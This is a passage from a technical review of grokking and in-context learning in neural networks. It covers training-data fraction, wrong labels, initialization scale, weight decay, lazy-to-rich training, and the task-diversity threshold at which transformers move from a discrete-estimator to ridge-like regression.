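The formula probably has the wrong shape near the critical size. It predicts that going from 30 to 25 percent of the data lengthens training by a factor of 1.45, whereas Power and colleagues measured a factor of five to eight. The comparison is loose because their networks were transformers learning permutations, but they saw the same kind of steep rise in every task that their networks learned. A power law also gives a finite time for any amount of data. At 5 percent of the table, it predicts training 39 times as long as at 30 percent, while the theory of circuit efficiency implies that below the critical size, the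 network never generalizes. Kataria's smallest fraction was 30 percent, so the experiment hardly tested the region where the formula and the theory differ.

Kataria also reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0. Nearly all configurations at or above it generalized, compared with fewer than 60 percent at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below the boundary the memorizing solution is stable, so more training would not help. This is doubtful, because many of the paper's runs with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 did generalize. At least part of the boundary may instead come from the experiment's limit of 150,000 steps. According to the formula, lowering weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 multiplies T by 4.4, so any run that would take more than about 34,000 steps at 1.0 would exceed the limit at 0.1.

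The formula is a useful summary of one type of network, and the finding that data matter far more than width looks solid within the tested range. But the formula is not a law, even in a modest sense, because Kataria varied neither the architecture nor the optimizer, and each exponent rests on three or four values. It also describes how fast networks generalize when they do, not which networks never will. Kataria fit a second model that includes the 59 runs that failed to generalize, and each condition changed the time to generalize in the same direction as before.

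### When some of the labels are wrong

In the experiments described so far, a network can fit all the training data either by memorizing it or by learning the rule. Doshi and colleagues changed this by giving some training sums random answers, which a network can fit only by memorizing them, though it still needs the rule to answer unseen sums. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97, varying the training fraction, the share of random answers and the weight decay.

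A network trained without weight decay on half the addition table, with 35 percent of the answers wrong, memorized about 1,650 wrong answers and still got nearly all unseen sums right. At a weight decay of 5, it reproduced only some of the wrong answers. At 15, it gave the true sum even for training examples with wrong labels, so its training accuracy was about 65 percent and its test accuracy 100 percent. At 20, it generalized and then lost everything it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero. With too little data or too many wrong labels, the networks only memorized.

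Doshi and colleagues looked for the two algorithms in individual neurons using the *inverse participation ratio*. This is computed by splitting a neuron's weights into waves, and it measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies. The ratio is close to 1 for a single wave and close to 1/97 for weights spread evenly over all frequencies. In the network that both memorized and generalized, the neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. Removing neurons from the lowest ratio upwards destroyed the memorized wrong answers and left test accuracy high. Removing them from the highest downwards did the reverse.

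A network can thus run both algorithms at once, in different neurons. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) suggests that the two are not always separated this way. In its experiments, networks recovered the rule internally even when about 80 percent of the labels were wrong, but fitting those labels suppressed the rule in the output. Memorizing and generalizing also remained mixed within neurons.

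Wrong labels also change the role of weight decay. The argument that its strength doesn't matter depends on the two circuits fitting the training data equally well and differing only in weight norm. With wrong labels, dropping the memorizing circuit raises the training loss, and the strength of weight decay determines whether the smaller weight norm makes up for that increase.

### Which examples, and not only how many

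The fraction of possible inputs that a network must train on to generalize differs between tasks. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights to compute ab + cd for four digits, modulo a number no larger than 10. With 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, all ten networks generalized modulo 8 but only four of ten modulo 10. With 3,000, all ten generalized for both moduli. Ootani attributes the difference mainly to the number of possible answers, but the number of distinct inputs also changes. Modulo 8, the digits 8 and 9 act like 0 and 1, which leaves 4,096 distinct inputs, so the same 2,000 examples cover more of the problem.

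Ootani also compared different ways of using 160 training examples. At a weight decay of 0.1, none of ten networks trained on all 160 examples of ab + cd modulo 10 generalized. When one network learned multiplication from 80 examples and another learned addition from the other 80, all ten pairs met the threshold of 70 percent accuracy on unseen inputs. The 160 examples cover 1.6 percent of the possible inputs to the full problem, but each set of 80 covers 80 percent of the inputs to its smaller problem. A single network that had to write out the intermediate results still failed every time.

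The paired networks could answer unseen inputs accurately without having learned the rules. One pair got 97 percent of answers right when the final addition was in the adding network's training data, and 10 percent right otherwise. A network that has stored 80 of 100 sums can answer most of the larger questions from memory. Whether a network counts as memorizing therefore depends on which part of the task the researcher holds back from training.

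Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, argue that the make-up of the data matters more than its size. They generated artificial worlds of facts and trained eight-layer transformers on all the stated facts and some of the facts that could be inferred from them. For instance, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, a network should infer when Barack's wife was born. One world had 2,000 entities with 20 stated facts each. With 7.2 inferred facts for every stated fact, a network fitted the training data after 14,000 steps, when it got at most 9 percent of unseen inferences right. It needed about 50 times as long to get nearly all of them right. A network trained at a ratio of 18 got 97 percent right before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change the delay between fitting the training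 data and generalizing.

The number of facts each network must store explains this result. Let A be the number of stated facts and φ the ratio of inferred to stated facts. A network that memorizes must store all A(1 + φ) facts. A network that reasons in two steps needs to store at most 2A, with one copy of the stated facts in its lower layers for the first step and another in its upper layers for the second. For any A, memorizing therefore takes at least (1 + φ)/2 times as much storage, which is 4.1 times for φ = 7.2 and 9.5 times for φ = 18.

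Wang and colleagues see this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. The two ideas are compatible if the weight needed by the generalizing algorithm can also grow with the data. An addition rule needs no more weight when a network sees more sums, but a reasoning circuit has to store the facts it uses. Doubling the number of entities therefore doubles the weight needed both to memorize and to generalize, and the critical dataset size grows in proportion to the number of entities.

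The experiment also does not separate the ratio from the share of possible inferences. In these worlds each stated fact leads to about 19 inferred ones, so a ratio of 7.2 covers 38 percent of all inferences and a ratio of 18 covers 95 percent. The ratio therefore measures the same thing as the data fraction in the earlier experiments. Changing the number of facts per entity would separate the two. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) defines a minimum ratio for each type of relation and describes such thresholds as approximate and dependent on the architecture.

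It is also uncertain whether the ratio selects between two algorithms. Wang and colleagues replaced a network's internal states with those from other inputs and found that the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) had little influence on the answer at first, but much more after the network generalized. They infer that the early network mostly memorized. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports the opposite for transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. On inferences from the same pool of facts, networks that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as those that had, and further training only connected memorized facts to that path. This difference in architecture could explain the conflict, since reused layers need only one copy of each fact.

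The make-up of the data also limits which facts a generalizing algorithm can handle. Even after 2 million steps, the networks of Wang and colleagues could not combine the 5 percent of facts that had never appeared in an inference during training. The upper layers had stored only facts that had served as the second step of an inference. When the task was instead to compare two entities by an attribute such as age, the networks looked up both facts in the same lower layers and succeeded with the reserved facts as well.

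## Initialization scale and weight decay in delayed generalization

With enough training data, a generalizing algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorizing one, yet many networks memorize first and generalize much later. The delay depends on how large the weights are at the start and how fast weight decay shrinks them. If training stops early, or if nothing shrinks the weights, these two conditions can also determine which algorithm the network learns.

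### Lazy and rich training

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and w₀ for its starting weights. Close to the start, the output depends on the weights approximately along a straight line:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly the output on x responds to each weight at initialization. Training is *lazy* if the linear approximation based on this gradient stays accurate until training ends. The gradients then act as fixed features, and training only adjusts how much each feature counts. Training is *rich* if the gradients change, which means the network builds new features.

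A lazy network can still compute a nonlinear function of x, because its fixed features can be nonlinear. But its prediction for a new input depends on how similar that input is to the training examples, as measured by the *neural tangent kernel*, K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′). The random initial weights w₀ determine this kernel before training begins.

A model with two weights shows why large starting weights make training lazy. Let the output be uv, where u plays the part of a feature and v the part of an output weight. Then

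uv = u₀v₀ + v₀(u − u₀) + u₀(v − v₀) + (u − u₀)(v − v₀).

The first three terms are the straight-line approximation, and the last one is its error. The error is small if the weights can reach the target while hardly moving.

Suppose the target is 1 and training starts from u = s and v = 0. Gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so it ends where uv = 1 and u² − v² = s².

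| Starting scale s | Final u | Final v | Final output according to the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0005 | 0.1000 | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 0.1 | 1.0025 | 0.9975 | 0.0998 |

At s = 10, the feature u grows by 0.005 percent, because u multiplies v by 10 and so a tiny change in v is enough. At s = 0.1, u has to grow tenfold, and the approximation misses 90 percent of the output.

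Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, note that training can also be made lazy by widening the network, multiplying its output by a large constant, or dividing the targets by a large constant. In the two-weight model, dividing the target by 100 has the same effect as starting with s ten times larger. Whether an initialization is large therefore depends on the target, and *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats the ratio of weights to target as the quantity that controls the delay in grokking.

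### Starting weights that are too large

Liu and colleagues multiplied the standard starting weights of several networks by a constant factor. In the simplest experiment, a student network learned from 100 examples to imitate a randomly initialized teacher network of the same shape.

| Factor on starting weights | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.03 | Weight decay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Generalizes fast | Generalizes fast | Generalizes fast |
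| 2 | Does not generalize | Generalizes late | Generalizes sooner |

At a factor of 2, weight decay did not affect the number of steps needed to fit the training examples, but the number needed to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay.

Larger starting weights also produced grokking on tasks that normally don't show it. Liu and colleagues produced it on handwritten digits by cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights. On 1,000 film reviews, a network with starting weights six times the usual size fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000, though less abruptly than in arithmetic. On a task that involved predicting a property of molecules, tripling the starting weights delayed the drop in test loss to around step 10,000, without weight decay.

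Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the size of the weight norm. They held the norm at a series of fixed values and minimized the training loss at each. At every norm above a critical value, the training loss was near zero, but the test loss was low only close to that value. A network that starts far above the critical norm quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. Weight decay γ then shrinks the norm in proportion to e^(−γt), so the norm takes time ln(w₀/w_c)/γ to fall from its starting value w₀ to the critical value w_c. For a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude, though some seeds consistently took longer than others. When they reduced the starting weights of such a transformer and kept its norm constant during training, test accuracy rose together with training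 accuracy and the delay nearly disappeared.

Networks trained on modular addition grok even with standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much the task depends on good features. With random embeddings, the rest of the network has to sort on the order of p² cases for modulus p, compared with p cases once the embeddings are well arranged. Sorting more cases takes larger weights, so a starting scale that suits the random embeddings is too large for the good ones. In digit recognition, poor features still give about 95 percent accuracy, so a late improvement is hard to notice.

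The weight norm alone cannot fully explain delayed generalization. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin et al., 2023) points out that in many ReLU networks, multiplying all weights by a positive constant c multiplies every output by a power of c. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so any classification possible at one norm is possible at every other. A large norm does change the path that training takes.

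### Grokking as a late change from lazy to rich

Kumar and colleagues propose that the memorizing solution in grokking is the lazy solution, in which the network fits the training data with its random starting features. If those features don't suit the task, the network generalizes only after training has changed them.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on a task where theory predicts how much data lazy and rich networks need. The input has D numbers, and the target is half the square of one weighted sum of them. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples, while a rich one can learn from about D. With an amount of data in between, a network can fit the examples lazily but has to change its features to generalize. They trained a network with one hidden layer by plain gradient descent, without weight decay. Its test loss first rose because the network was fitting a quadratic target with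 starting features that favoured linear functions. The loss fell later, as the weights turned towards the direction that determines the target.

Laziness can be controlled directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant α and dividing the learning rate by α², so that early training runs at the same speed for every α. In experiments, larger values of α lengthened the delay and small values removed it. The same adjustment worked on handwritten digits and on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Because changing α doesn't change the starting weights, this is good evidence that large weights cause the delay by making training lazy.

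Weight decay works against lazy training because it shrinks all weights, regardless of the values the approximation requires. In the transformer, α = 0.5 with a weight decay of 1 gave a long delay in generalization. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. The threshold for grokking in α therefore depends on the weight decay, and vice versa.

Laziness matters only if the starting features are bad for the task. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this by ranking the label patterns that the starting kernel can represent from easiest to hardest, then training on different ones. With the easiest pattern, the network generalized at once. With the 70th it grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized on the available data.

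The transformer left its linear approximation early in training but still generalized late. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

### Two biases and the time between them

Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the *implicit bias* of a training procedure is its tendency to reach some of them rather than others. Lyu and colleagues proved that this bias changes during training when the starting weights are large and weight decay is small. The network first settles on the solution given by the kernel at initialization, then moves towards the solution with the smallest weights.

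A small version of one of their models shows the difference. The output is

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂,

and all four weights start at the same large value α. Call the two bracketed factors c₁ and c₂. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, ½) with target 1, so that any pair with c₁ + ½c₂ = 1 fits it. The lazy solution is c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 0.4, which spreads the credit in proportion to the inputs. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is |c₁| + |c₂|, which is 1.2 for this solution but 1 for c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0. Weight decay therefore favours the solution that uses a single input. On the new input (0, 1), the lazy solution outputs 0.4 and the other outputs 0.

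The time of the switch follows from the decay. While training is lazy, the direction of the weights hardly changes but their size falls as αe^(−λt), where λ is the weight decay. The weights reach ordinary size at

t = (1/λ) ln α.

For large enough α, the network is still at the lazy solution at 99 percent of this time. Before 101 percent, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest-weight solution, which are necessary but not sufficient. The proof explains why the transition is late and abrupt. It assumes continuous training, smooth activations and a limit in which α grows and λ shrinks together.

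Lyu and colleagues trained a ReLU network of width 1,024 on 40 percent of the sums modulo 97. It fitted the training sums within a million steps and generalized after about ten million. At the learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, weight decay alone would take 5 million steps to shrink a weight to 37 percent of its size, so the delay has the expected order of magnitude. Starting weights up to 100 times larger delayed generalization further, as did weaker weight decay.

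In another experiment, the two solutions are recognizably a lookup table and a rule. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, from 5 percent of its entries. The proof shows that, for a model of this kind, the lazy solution reproduces the entries it has seen and puts 0 everywhere else. The late solution uses the fact that every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps for this set-up, about a quarter of the observed number.

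The late solution can be better or worse than the early one. When the true rule involved only 3 of 100,000 input numbers, 256 examples were far too few for the lazy solution but enough for the late one, and the network grokked. When Lyu and colleagues instead generated 32 examples from a rule that suits the lazy solution, test accuracy first reached 100 percent and then fell to nearly 50 percent, which they call *misgrokking*. Starting scale and weight decay thus determine which bias acts at a given time, but whether that bias leads to the right rule depends on the task.

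### Regions of weight decay

*Towards Understanding Grokking* maps training outcomes onto a diagram with four regions. In *comprehension*, a network fits the training data and generalizes at about the same time, while in *grokking*, it generalizes much later than it fits the training data. In *memorization*, it fits the training data but doesn't generalize, and in *confusion*, it doesn't fit even the training data. The main axes are the learning rate and weight decay of the decoder, the part of the network that turns the embeddings into an answer. Another version uses the embeddings' separate learning rate as an axis. Comprehension and grokking lie between memorization and confusion, so a network can fail to generalize at either extreme.

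The preprint *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) locates the weight-decay boundaries for generalization more precisely. Verma trained four-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97. In 210 runs, the weight decay at which half of the networks generalized was 0.0158 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200), and nearly all generalized at 0.1. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to generalize from 1,090 passes through the data to 83. At a weight decay of 10, all attention heads produced identical patterns and the networks did not generalize.

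The weight-decay threshold varies with the experimental setup and the architecture. When Verma pooled four arithmetic operations and gave every run 10,000 passes, the estimate for the same small transformer was 0.0077, outside the first interval. Verma attributes the difference to the mix of tasks and the choice of decay values. As in earlier experiments with a fixed training length, some networks below the threshold might still generalize with more training. With the number of passes held fixed, the threshold was 0.0511 for an MLP, 0.0365 for an LSTM (a network that reads its input one symbol at a time) and 0.0144 for Mamba, a newer sequential architecture.

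The second axis of Verma's map is the number of parameters. At a weight decay of 1, the network with 0.82 million parameters generalized reliably, while the one with 85 million collapsed to identical attention patterns within 3,000 passes. Verma separately varied the number of attention heads at a fixed width, which affected how much the heads diverged from one another after the network had generalized. Heads with more dimensions diverged more, up to about 16 dimensions per head.

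Some networks also stopped generalizing as training continued on the same data. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 passes, with five seeds at each of four weight decays. All five networks kept generalizing at a decay of 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1 and four at 2. In one run at a decay of 1, test accuracy ended at 46 percent. Verma concludes that collapse is more common at stronger decay, but if decay made no difference, there would still be a 28 percent chance that none of the four failures fell in the weakest-decay group. The experiment shows that late collapse happens and depends on the seed, but it is too small to show how collapse depends on decay.

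### Weight decay against architecture

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, argue that the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing depends much more on optimization and regularization than on architecture. When they trained on 20 percent of the sums modulo 97, the average delay was 50,800 steps for one-layer transformers and 45,600 for four-layer MLPs.

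This comparison shows less than the paper claims. Manir and Rupa describe the settings as matched, but the transformers used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, and the MLPs used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005. Each architecture had settings that suited it, so the similar delays do not show what happens when only the architecture changes. In Verma's experiments, the weight decay at which networks began to generalize was more than three times higher for the MLP than for Mamba.

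Manir and Rupa's results for four-layer MLPs are more informative. With a width of 256, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.002, none of five networks generalized. With a width of 512, a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0005, all five did. They first suggest that the narrow networks were stuck in a memorizing solution, but later suggest that weight decay was too strong for the networks to memorize at all. Their results list no step at which these networks fitted the training data. This supports the second explanation, which would place the networks in the confusion region.

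The change of recipe still doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. The learning rate times the decay, which sets how fast the weights shrink, differs by only a quarter between the two recipes. The cause could be the greater width, the higher learning rate or the weaker penalty relative to the loss. The result also depends on the activation function. The networks described here used GELU. With ReLU, the number of networks that generalized rose from two of five under the first recipe to all five under the second, but with tanh, an S-shaped function, it fell from three to two.

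### Grokking without weight decay or large starting weights

Delayed generalization also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues saw it in an early run, and Kumar and colleagues saw it in a network with 100 hidden neurons trained by plain gradient descent on 90 percent of the sums modulo 23. That network's weight norm increased as it grokked. This contradicts any explanation in which the norm has to fall, including the one based on circuit efficiency if it is meant to cover every case. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites further evidence against such explanations. In one result, networks trained on digits and film reviews grokked without weight decay while their norm rose. In another, a sparse subnetwork generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm.

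Defenders of the lazy-to-rich account can reply that it requires neither weight decay nor large weights. A network can be lazy because its output scale is large or its targets are small, and gradient descent can change its features without weight decay, but the change may take far longer. Lyu and colleagues trained their network for modular addition without decay and increased the learning rate as the loss fell, to speed up the late phase. Test accuracy rose from about 0 to 100 percent between times 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, where time is the sum of the learning rates. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formalizes the two phases as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one, and it also treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the change.

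Later work has not settled how much the weight norm matters. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal relationship between the norm and the delay in generalization unclear. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* argues that the norm has a causal role, but calls the earlier evidence for a critical norm "purely observational".

The reply also makes the lazy-to-rich account harder to test. It allows many sources of laziness besides a large starting norm, so laziness has to be measured separately. One could train the straight-line approximation alongside the network and see when their predictions diverge. By that measure, the account fails for at least one case of delayed generalization, the linear regression of Miller and colleagues. The approximation is exact there throughout training, so the delay must have another cause.

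## Task diversity and the choice between Bayesian and ridge-like in-context learning

Linear regression is also the usual test case for *in-context learning*, in which a network infers a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A language model does this when it is given a few English words with their Italian translations and translates the next word. A network trained on many tasks can respond to such a prompt by recognizing one of its training tasks or by working out the task from the examples alone. Which method it learns depends largely on *task diversity*, the number of distinct tasks in the training data.

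### Regression inside a prompt

A task is a vector w of D hidden numbers. The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, in which each x is a list of D random numbers and

y = w · x + noise.

The network never sees w. It reads the pairs, receives one more x and has to predict its y.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M vectors w from a Gaussian distribution and trained transformers only on the M regression tasks those vectors defined. Each training prompt combined one of the vectors with fresh inputs and fresh noise. No prompt repeated, so the network could memorize only the M vectors. The researchers tested it on the training tasks and on tasks defined by new vectors from the same Gaussian.

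### Two Bayesian predictors

The prediction of y with the smallest average squared error is an average over all the vectors w that could have produced the examples, each weighted by its probability given those examples. These probabilities depend on the *prior*, the probability of each w before seeing any examples.

If the prior contains only the M training vectors, all equally likely, the result is the *discrete estimator* (dMMSE in the literature):

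ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).

Eᵢ is the sum of wᵢ's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the noise variance. This is the memorizing predictor, which is best if the training tasks are the only tasks.

If the prior is the whole Gaussian, the result is *ridge regression*:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the inputs in the prompt, y is the list of their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Without σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. That term pulls the estimate towards zero, which matters most when the prompt has few examples. Ridge regression is the generalizing predictor because it uses no information about the individual training tasks.

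For example, a one-dimensional problem might have two training tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, a noise variance of 0.25, and a prompt with one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.2. The squared error is 0.64 for +1 and 1.44 for −1, so the two tasks get weights proportional to e^(−1.28) = 0.278 and e^(−2.88) = 0.056. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.17, so the discrete estimator gives 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. Ridge regression gives 0.2/(1 + 0.25) = 0.16.

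| Prompt | Discrete estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| One pair with x = 1, y = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Five such pairs | 0.999 | 0.19 |
| One pair with x = 1, y = 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

If the task is new, with a true w of 0.2, more examples push the discrete estimator toward +1, which is wrong but is the closest vector in its prior. If the true w is 1, the discrete estimator is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression needs more.

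### What "non-Bayesian" means

Both predictors are Bayesian, ridge regression under a Gaussian prior over tasks and the discrete estimator under a prior over only the training tasks. The title of the 2023 paper calls the ridge-like behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the Bayesian answer for the training tasks. The discrete estimator has the lowest possible loss on those tasks, so a network that ends up close to ridge regression has a higher training loss than the minimum.

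Much of the disagreement over whether in-context learning is Bayesian comes from this choice of prior. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on enough prompts matches the Bayesian prediction for a mixture of tasks almost exactly, and that the regression coefficients implied by its outputs match the Bayesian ones. A stricter question is whether a network's predictions fit any prior. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's predictions must stay the same on average as its own samples are added to the sequence. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work that found language models violating a condition of this type, called a martingale condition.

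### The task-diversity threshold

The base model of Raventós and colleagues had 8 layers, 128-dimensional embeddings and 2 attention heads. The tasks had 8 dimensions, and the noise variance was 0.25. Each prompt had 16 pairs, and the network predicted every y from the pairs before it, so each prompt contained 16 regression problems, with 0 to 15 examples. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts, or 128 million prompts, whatever the value of M.

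With up to about 2⁶ = 64 training tasks, the network did as well as the discrete estimator on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its loss moved gradually towards that of ridge regression. At 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tasks, it did better than the discrete estimator on vectors halfway between two training vectors, but worse than ridge regression. At 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression on those vectors too.

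The loss shows only a smooth crossover, and the evidence for a boundary comes from giving the network more data per task. Raventós and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each estimator, then doubled and quadrupled the number of prompts per step. More prompts should help a network memorize its training tasks, and with up to 2¹⁴ tasks they did move its predictions away from ridge regression and towards the discrete estimator. Above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, extra data moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. The threshold was the same when they doubled the number of steps instead. Only the number of prompts per task seemed to matter, since runs with 128, 256 and 512 prompts per step ended up alike when the number of steps was adjusted to compensate.

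More data increases the difference between networks on the two sides of the threshold, so Raventós and colleagues conclude that the crossover would become a sharp transition with unlimited data per task. They extrapolate this from a fourfold range of data. One objection is that a network trained on many tasks sees fewer prompts for each, so it may not have had time to memorize the tasks.

They tested this on a smaller model, with 4 layers and embeddings of 64 numbers, because long training runs took less compute. Its threshold was near 2^11.5, or about 2,900 tasks, and stayed there with eight times as much data. With few tasks, these small networks first approached ridge regression and then turned away from it towards the discrete estimator. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) also describes this reversal for intermediate numbers of tasks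 (M). The number of training steps before the turn grew as M^0.47, so doubling the number of tasks multiplied it by about 1.4. Above 2^10 tasks, the networks kept getting closer to ridge regression throughout 2 million steps.

Raventós and colleagues take the break as a sign that networks with many tasks learn in a different way, rather than just memorizing more slowly. The break is suggestive, but it comes at 2¹⁰ tasks and the threshold at 2^11.5, so the two tests place the change at different numbers of tasks. Also, a network that would turn toward memorizing after 3 million steps looks the same at 2 million as one that never will, and the learning rate had fallen to zero by then. The basic effect does not depend on this argument. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds that more tasks turn a memorizing predictor into a generalizing one in all its settings, which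 include regression and drawing balls from urns.

The weights also give some independent evidence. Raventós and colleagues averaged the weights of a small network trained on M tasks with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks, then compared the averaged network's performance with that of the two originals. With fewer than 2¹³ tasks, the averaged network did much worse. With more, it did nearly as well, which suggests that the two original networks had reached the same region of weight space.

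### More than a blurred memory

A network that cannot store tens of thousands of vectors precisely might store them roughly, which would help it on new tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training vector in the discrete estimator's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the network still did better on new tasks than this smoothed estimator.

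They also drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Ridge regression is no longer the best predictor for these tasks, so they compared the network with one trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold again lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and above it the network approached the best predictor for the new distribution. Above the threshold, these networks thus learn a predictor suited to the task distribution, which coincides with ridge regression only when that distribution is Gaussian.

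### What moves the threshold

| Condition | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, raised over three orders of magnitude | Lower |
| Embedding size, small model | Higher |
| Embedding size, base model | No change |
| Number of layers, small model | Higher |
| Task dimension 8, 16, 32 | About 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵, 2¹⁶ |

Weight decay lowers the threshold, but it also moves the predictions of networks above the threshold further from ridge regression. The discrete estimator fits the training tasks better than ridge regression does, so training must balance a lower loss against smaller weights, as it does with the mislabelled sums in modular addition. If storing M vectors takes more weight than computing ridge regression, stronger decay should favour ridge regression from a smaller M.

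A limit on storage can explain at most part of the task diversity threshold. The base model has eight times as many weights as the small one, by the usual count for this architecture (12 times the square of the embedding size per layer), and its threshold is also about eight times as high, which suggests such a limit. But widening the base model didn't move its threshold. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity matters only up to a certain size, which the base model has passed.

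When Raventós and colleagues raised the dimension, they also lengthened the prompts in proportion, raised the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed, and used a larger network with 12 layers. The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the dimension. The discrete estimator needs far more tasks as the dimension grows, because it does well on a new task only if a training vector lies nearby. In D dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest of M random vectors shrinks roughly as M^(−1/D), so halving it takes 2^D times as many tasks, which is 256 times as many in 8 dimensions and more than 4 billion times as many in 32. With 2²⁰ tasks, the trained networks stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension, while the discrete estimator moved further from it as the dimension grew.

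### A model that can be solved exactly

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for a much simpler network, a single layer of linear attention. Ordinary attention turns its raw scores into proportions that add up to 1, a step called softmax, and linear attention leaves this step out. Once they drop the weights that contribute little or nothing, the layer's prediction is, apart from one small extra term,

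ŷ = xᵀΓz, with z = (d/ℓ)(y₁x₁ + … + y_ℓ x_ℓ).

Here d is the dimension of the task, ℓ is the number of examples in the prompt, and Γ is a d × d matrix of trained parameters. The inputs have variance 1/d, so each product yᵢxᵢ equals w/d on average and z is a noisy estimate of w. The layer corrects this estimate with Γ and takes its dot product with the new input. Since the prediction is linear in Γ, training is a least-squares problem with an explicit solution, so it can be analyzed without tracking the steps of gradient descent.

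Lu and colleagues let all the sizes grow together while keeping three ratios fixed. The prompt length ℓ and the number of training tasks k grow in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts n grows in proportion to d², the number of entries in Γ. Write κ for k/d. They measure generalization by the gap g, which is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Ridge regression has a gap of zero. When prompts are long and training prompts plentiful, the gap of the linear layer is

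g = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and g = 0 if κ > 1,

where ρ is the noise variance and c is the ratio of n/d² to ℓ/d.

Without noise, the gap is 1 − κ. In 100 dimensions, for example, 50 training vectors span 50 directions. On average, half of a new vector's squared length lies in the other 50, about which Γ contains no information from training, so the gap is one half. With 100 or more vectors, the training tasks cover every direction.

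At κ = 1 the gap reaches zero continuously, but its slope changes abruptly. Lu and colleagues call this a phase transition without specifying its order. By the convention in physics it would be a continuous, or second-order, transition. The kink exists only in the limit of long prompts. For prompts of finite length the curve is smooth, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ when there are many tasks. Parts of the derivation rely on heuristics that simulations support but that have not been fully proved.

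The layer cannot implement the discrete estimator because it applies the same Γ to every prompt, so it cannot pick one vector out of many. When κ is below 1, it memorizes the directions that the training tasks occupy. This memorization is therefore a different algorithm from the one that the 2023 transformers learned on few tasks.

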